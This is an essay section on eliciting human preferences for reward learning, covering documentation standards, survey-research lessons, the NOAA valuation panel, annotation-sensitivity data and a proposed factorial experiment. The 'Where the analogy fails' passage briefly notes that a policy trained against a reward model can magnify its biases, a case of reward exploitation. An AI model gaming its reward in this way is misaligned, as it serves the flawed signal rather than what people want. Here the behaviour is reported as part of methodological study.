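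A method's average success rate depends on how the team counts failed runs. Suppose a method averages 90 per cent success over eight runs and crashes in two others. Its overall average is 90 per cent if the team leaves out the crashes and 72 per cent if it counts them as zero. Either figure may be useful, but readers need to know which one they are reading. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 29 rejected revisions before it had valid code for every run. The final functions all passed the checks, so releasing only those would have made the model look more dependable than it was.

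Their release also includes the prompts, replies, thresholds and results for each seed. If retraining on the frozen reward functions reproduces the original results, any remaining difference must come from the reward functions the language model writes today.

### Documentation standards and checklists

Several standards list what teams should record. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a set of questions about crowdsourced data. The questions cover how the team formulated the task, who the annotators were, which platform the team used and how it will maintain the dataset. They suit studies that collect preferences from people, because a team repeating such a study needs to know how the first team recruited and instructed its participants.

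In the same year, Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for documenting reinforcement learning systems. Developers write down what the system optimises, why they chose that goal and what they expect to happen, and they update the document as the system changes. If a project revises its instructions or reward model every few weeks, the report can show which version produced a given result, whereas a paper usually describes only the last version or blends several.

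Conference checklists are shorter and reach many more researchers. *MABSplit* (2022), a paper on training decision forests, includes a checklist where the researchers report whether they included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. They answer yes or no and can add an explanation. A "yes" shows that they considered the question, but not that the code runs or that another person could follow the instructions.

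Several leading conferences have adopted such guidelines and checklists, but Pandita and colleagues write that their effectiveness "is yet to be determined". Reminders may help, since Pandita and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 84 per cent of 901 respondents were unaware or unsure of the sources of variance in their models. But people who don't know that padding or batch size can change a score will not think to record them under "instructions" on a form. A conference could test its checklist by having someone rerun a random sample of the papers whose checklists were marked "yes".

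The evidence for releasing the materials themselves is more concrete, though it comes from individual cases. Huang and colleagues depended on OpenAI's published comparisons and code to reimplement the summarisation study, and they could not explain one of their results because the records of the label batches were sparse.

### Privacy, cost and commercial secrecy

Anonymous identifiers do not guarantee anonymity. They link all of a person's answers, and they are more useful to researchers when combined with age, gender and country, but those details can also single a person out. D3code has about 205 annotators per country on average. Splitting them by two genders and three age groups would give groups of about 34, and adding occupation or education could leave some people as the only member of their group. Free-text comments and prompts from people's own chat histories can identify them directly.

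A team can replace platform account numbers with random ones, publish broad age bands, and share sensitive fields only with researchers who sign an agreement. It should decide this before recruiting, because it can't easily ask thousands of former annotators for permission later. It should also attach a licence so that later users know what they may do with the ratings. Homan and colleagues note that the Stanford toxicity data have no published licence. If a team can't publish individual labels, it can still report the item, annotator and residual variances, which another team can use to plan its own study.

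Publishing a log or a set of instructions costs little once the files exist, but collecting a new round of labels means paying for all of them. Reinforcement learning with 20 seeds per method may also be too expensive for large models. In that case, a team can compare the methods using many seeds on a small model and a few on the large one, and limit its claim about the large model to what those few seeds support.

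Companies may regard their comparisons, instructions and reward models as trade secrets. They can still publish the question and answer format, the number of annotators, the agreement on repeated items and the spread in results between random seeds. A company could also let an outside team rerun the analysis on the company's computers and report whether the figures match. That would check the computation, but other researchers could not collect the labels again without the full instructions and the items that annotators judged.

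## The case for studying elicitation methods in their own right

Most reward-learning papers describe their elicitation protocol in a section or an appendix, but their experiments test something else, such as a new loss function. Several researchers argue that experiments should test the protocol itself, though they call for different experiments.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect some ways of asking a question to produce better answers than others, because they interact differently with human biases. They proposed studying this without machine learning, with people playing both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems could not yet debate in natural language. In one informal trial, a layperson judged a debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, one of whom was lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar,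 and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a small change in protocol might matter.

Language models can now play the debaters, as they did for Khan and colleagues. Researchers still don't know whether a team can recognise good judges in advance, whether those judges' skill carries over to new subjects, or which wordings people answer most reliably. When Irving and Askell announced the paper, OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to work on such experiments.

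Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. An earlier title of their paper called measuring preferences "a social science problem". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the interface as a tool for alignment. Their approach suits a team that wants to keep a particular preference model because it simplifies the algorithm or reduces the data it needs.

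Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how subtle changes affect users. He also mentions an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. She may favour replies that agree with her. Liu, Shi and Sun include experimental design in their proposed research agenda for statisticians.

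### What survey researchers learned

Survey researchers have studied questions in their own right for decades. For example, people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. Respondents also tend to settle for a good-enough answer, and some give false answers to shorten the questionnaire.

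These findings allowed Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, to predict that the layout of a labelling task would affect the labels and any model trained on them. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with three people per tweet. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on each group's labels, using ten seeds per version. They tested every classifier on labels from all five groups:

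| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
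| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct classification for tweets with and without the label. The single-screen design, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common, produced the fewest labels of both kinds and the worst classifier for offensive language.

The largest differences in labelling are convincing, but the smallest are doubtful. The 6.7-point range for hate speech is more than four standard errors if one person's labels are as correlated as in the earlier budget example (0.08). The paper reports t = 5.93 for the 1.4-point effect of order in the second and third rows, but even a simple test that treated all 18,000 labels as independent would give about 2. The accuracy differences are only 2 to 3 points, and new groups of annotators might produce a different ranking.

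Some survey researchers have also examined RLHF directly. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF with survey practice and conclude that it does not adequately define what it measures, which population it covers or how it combines answers. They base this on a critical reading of documents OpenAI has made public since 2017, so they may have missed checks that the company carried out but never described.

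### How a dispute over an oil spill produced guidelines

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells. They describe a plan to protect a coastline, for example, and ask people what it is worth to them. The method became bitterly disputed after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Many people who would never visit the Alaskan coast might still value it, and a questionnaire was one of the few ways to estimate how much.

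The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to set rules for assessing damage from oil spills. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) therefore convened a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, that included Howard Schuman, a former director of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that contingent valuation surveys could provide useful evidence if they followed strict guidelines on design, administration and analysis.

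The guidelines gave researchers specific claims to test. The panel recommended asking people to vote for or against a plan, as in a referendum, and suggested adding a "would not vote" option. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, tested that option in face-to-face interviews, using the questionnaire from Alaska's study of the spill. The result can depend on how the analyst counts those answers, as it can with ties in reward learning. If 50 people vote for a plan, 35 vote against and 15 would not vote, support is 59 per cent if the analyst leaves out the non-voters and 50 per cent if the analyst counts them as opponents.

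The panel did not end the dispute. Three years later, in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) described a "highly charged debate" since the spill. But the two sides could now argue about published recommendations, which researchers could test one at a time.

Whitfill and Slocum have already used a contingent valuation question with annotators, asking how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another. The panel preferred a vote at a stated price to an open-ended question like this one. A team could randomly assign annotators to the two forms and see which produces the better reward model.

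### Where the analogy fails

A survey usually estimates a quantity, such as the share of people who support a plan, so a small bias makes the estimate only slightly wrong. A reward model also has to score outputs that no annotator has seen, and training a policy against it can magnify a small bias, as happened with the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Standards strict enough for an opinion poll may therefore be too loose for reward learning.

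Teams that train AI systems also have more freedom than pollsters. A pollster can't train respondents without changing the opinions she wants to measure. Irving and Askell see alignment as closer to engineering, because a team may train its judges, select the best ones or drop questions that people answer badly. This freedom makes the answers easier to improve, but it makes it less clear whose opinions they represent.

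The replies being judged also change faster than survey questions do. A polling organisation can repeat a question for decades, but Lambert notes that preference data work best when the replies come from the current family of models. A finding about one model's replies may not hold for its successor's.

Finally, the NOAA panel existed because a law required the government to set rules and the two sides had strong reasons to attack each other's surveys. Reward learning has no comparable forum. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. This makes it hard for outsiders to dispute the questionnaires, which they have never seen.

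One advantage of reward learning over contingent valuation is that researchers can check people's answers by training a system on them and letting the same people use it. In contingent valuation, researchers can rarely make respondents pay for a good, such as a coastline, to see if they meant what they said.

### A factorial experiment in several laboratories

A factorial experiment varies several features and tests every combination. Four of Kern and colleagues' versions form a small factorial experiment that combines two question orders with two ways of dividing the work. When annotators finished each tweet before moving on, asking about offensive language first or second made almost no difference (58.5 against 58.8 per cent). When they labelled all the tweets for one category before starting the other, the share was 59.0 per cent with offensive language first and 54.4 per cent with it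 second. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second batch. The difference between these two effects is only about two standard errors under the earlier assumption, so the experiment needs repeating. But a team that had tested order only in the tweet-by-tweet layout would have concluded that order doesn't matter.

A study of chatbot replies could vary these three features:

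| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which reply would you rather receive? | Which reply should an AI give? |
| Format | Choose one | Rate each |
| Judge | The person who wrote the prompt | Someone else |

This gives eight combinations. With 40 annotators per combination and 50 pairs per annotator, the study needs 320 people and 16,000 judgements. Every comparison between two versions of a feature uses all 320 people, so three separate experiments would need 960 people to reach the same precision.

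Suppose the outcome is how often people favour the longer reply, and the variances are those in the earlier budget example. The standard error of each feature's effect is then about 1.8 percentage points, and the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. The standard error is twice as large for an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, so detecting an interaction of 5 points with the same probability would take four times as many people.

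The team would then measure these effects in trained models. It could train five reward models for each combination, each with a new seed and a new resample of the annotators, and one policy against each reward model. That gives 40 policies, 20 for each version of a feature. New people would judge the policies' replies in both formats, since judging in only one could favour the policies trained on it. The team would also train a few policies on shuffled labels to measure how much improvement occurs without real preferences.

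Several laboratories should run the same plan with their own annotators. If the true effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of τ, and each laboratory estimates its own effect with a standard error of s, the average over L laboratories has a standard error of

√( (τ² + s²) / L ).

With a standard deviation between laboratories of τ = 4 points and a standard error within each laboratory of s = 1.8 points, one laboratory's result estimates the general effect with a standard error of 4.4 points. Doubling its annotators reduces this only to 4.2, while using six laboratories reduces it to 1.8. The next team can also use the spread between laboratories to judge how far its own result is likely to differ from the average. ReproHum has shown that laboratories can coordinate repetitions of human evaluations.

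Existing studies have done parts of this. Kern and colleagues had many annotators but trained classifiers, not reward models or policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied how changes to the interface affected learned rewards and the resulting behaviour, but only in grid worlds and mostly with 9 or 10 people per group.

### Averaging and better noise models

Random errors hardly matter in a large dataset because they cancel out, as many developers would point out, but differences caused by the elicitation method may not. Kern and colleagues compared labels collected with different designs, and the predictions of classifiers trained on them, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For offensive language, the four versions with separate questions had an average agreement with one another of 0.72 in their labels and 0.88 in their classifiers'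 predictions, so training seems to have smoothed out some of the noise. Their average agreement with the single-screen version rose only from 0.65 to 0.71. The gap between these two averages therefore widened from 0.07 in the labels to 0.17 in the predictions.

Irving and Askell make a related point about majority votes. If 101 independent judges are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If a misleading question lowers each judge's accuracy to 45 per cent, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further.

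Better statistical models can correct some shared errors. As the earlier example of an AI annotator showed, a team can estimate the advantage of coming first along with the rewards if it varies the order of the answers. But suppose the screen layout makes long replies look more thorough. The preference model would then be

P(A chosen) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + c × (length of A − length of B) ),

where c is the effect of the layout. If every annotator saw the same layout, c could equally well be part of the reward, because people may simply like longer replies. No fitting method can separate the two without extra information or assumptions. Randomly varying the layout at least reveals how much c changes between designs.

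Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models can represent many inconsistencies, but argue that the four types of answer they describe still need to be treated differently. Elicitation experiments complement noise models by producing the variation the models need.

### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

If developers stop using human labels, research on how to collect them loses much of its value. Lambert says that many new teams already avoid the cost of human labels by using AI feedback or existing reward models. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human preferences may become less central, but consider them essential for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

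Task design also affects the labels that AI annotators give. In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were sensitive to task structure in the way people are. The title of *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) suggests that a language model can label consistently and still be affected by design. Factorial experiments on AI annotators are cheap because a program can run every combination on every item. But they can't replace experiments on people, because teams still need human answers to check whether an AI annotator's labels match what people want.

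This objection is strong for tasks with checkable answers. It is weaker for tone, advice or the limits of acceptable behaviour, where the problem mostly shifts from what annotators are shown to how the prompt is written.

### Whether findings carry over

Irving and Askell respond to worries about changing technology by writing, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They also expect comparative findings, such as that one form of debate is more reliable than another, to carry over better than absolute success rates.

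But people's reactions to AI change. Lambert observes that since reasoning models arrived, users can take a very fast reply as a sign of lower intelligence. An earlier experiment on reply speed might have found the opposite. Comparisons also don't always carry over to new settings, as happened with the regret training when people moved to a new map.

The objection that elicitation findings are too specific to generalise is still strong. Survey research suggests some general patterns, such as opinion questions being more sensitive to how they are asked, but nobody has shown which of these patterns hold across reward-learning tasks. Repeating the same study plan in several laboratories and on several tasks would test this directly.

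### The cost of diagnosis

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every annotation would be expensive, and recommend small sets of repeated items or targeted checks. They leave open how much checking is needed to improve the data.

The labels for the factorial experiment are affordable. At Skywork's 10 to 70 cents per pair, 16,000 judgements would cost between $1,600 and $11,200. A data company might charge much more, but Lambert estimates that even a smaller preference-data contract costs about $500,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks, and he expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches while they refine the instructions. During those early batches, they could randomly assign annotators to different protocols and learn from data they might otherwise discard.

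Training 40 policies could cost more than the labels, and teams on a tight schedule may not want to delay a model for an experiment. Lambert also warns that the default terms of data contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data, so a company that pays for a good experiment might still be unable to share all the results.

The calculation could change at a larger scale. Irving and Askell can't rule out that aligning very capable systems will take tens of millions of short human interactions. At 10 cents each, ten million would cost $1 million, so an experiment that shows beforehand that a question misleads people could save far more than it costs.

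### Training people to suit an algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their values, but training annotators to suit an algorithm may still look like manipulation. Outside such experiments, nobody knows an annotator's reward function, so a team can't easily tell whether training changed her values or only how she expressed them.

The distinction is even less clear if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people form many preferences while answering. There may then be no earlier preference for the team to preserve, and even an untrained annotator answering a plain question is responding to someone's design. Still, explaining a rule and letting people reject it is more acceptable than choosing a wording because it produces convenient answers.

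A team can tell annotators what the training is for and later ask whether the resulting system behaves as they want. It can also avoid committing to a single rule by collecting separate answers under different preference models, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. In their lottery example, judging by partial return shows the learner that winning is better than losing, while judging by regret shows it that buying a ticket was a bad decision. The learner needs both facts, and asking for them separately means people don't have to be pushed to judge everything the same way.

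### The unmeasured benefit to trained policies

The strongest remaining objection is that researchers have rarely measured whether better elicitation produces better policies. Ghafouri and colleagues did not even train a reward model, Bansal and colleagues stopped at best-of-n selection, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used only small grid worlds.

Money spent on elicitation could also be put to other uses. The task layouts in Kern and colleagues' study changed a classifier's accuracy by 3 points at most, far less than pair selection changed Melikidze and colleagues' benchmark scores. The two scales aren't comparable, but wording and layout may matter less than the choice of outputs to judge.

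Ghafouri and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they say that AI researchers have their priorities inverted. The evidence does justify at least one large experiment that measures how several protocol features affect trained policies. A null result would be useful too. If all eight protocols produced policies that people liked about equally, with a margin of error of a point or two, teams could use the cheapest and spend the savings on better pairs.
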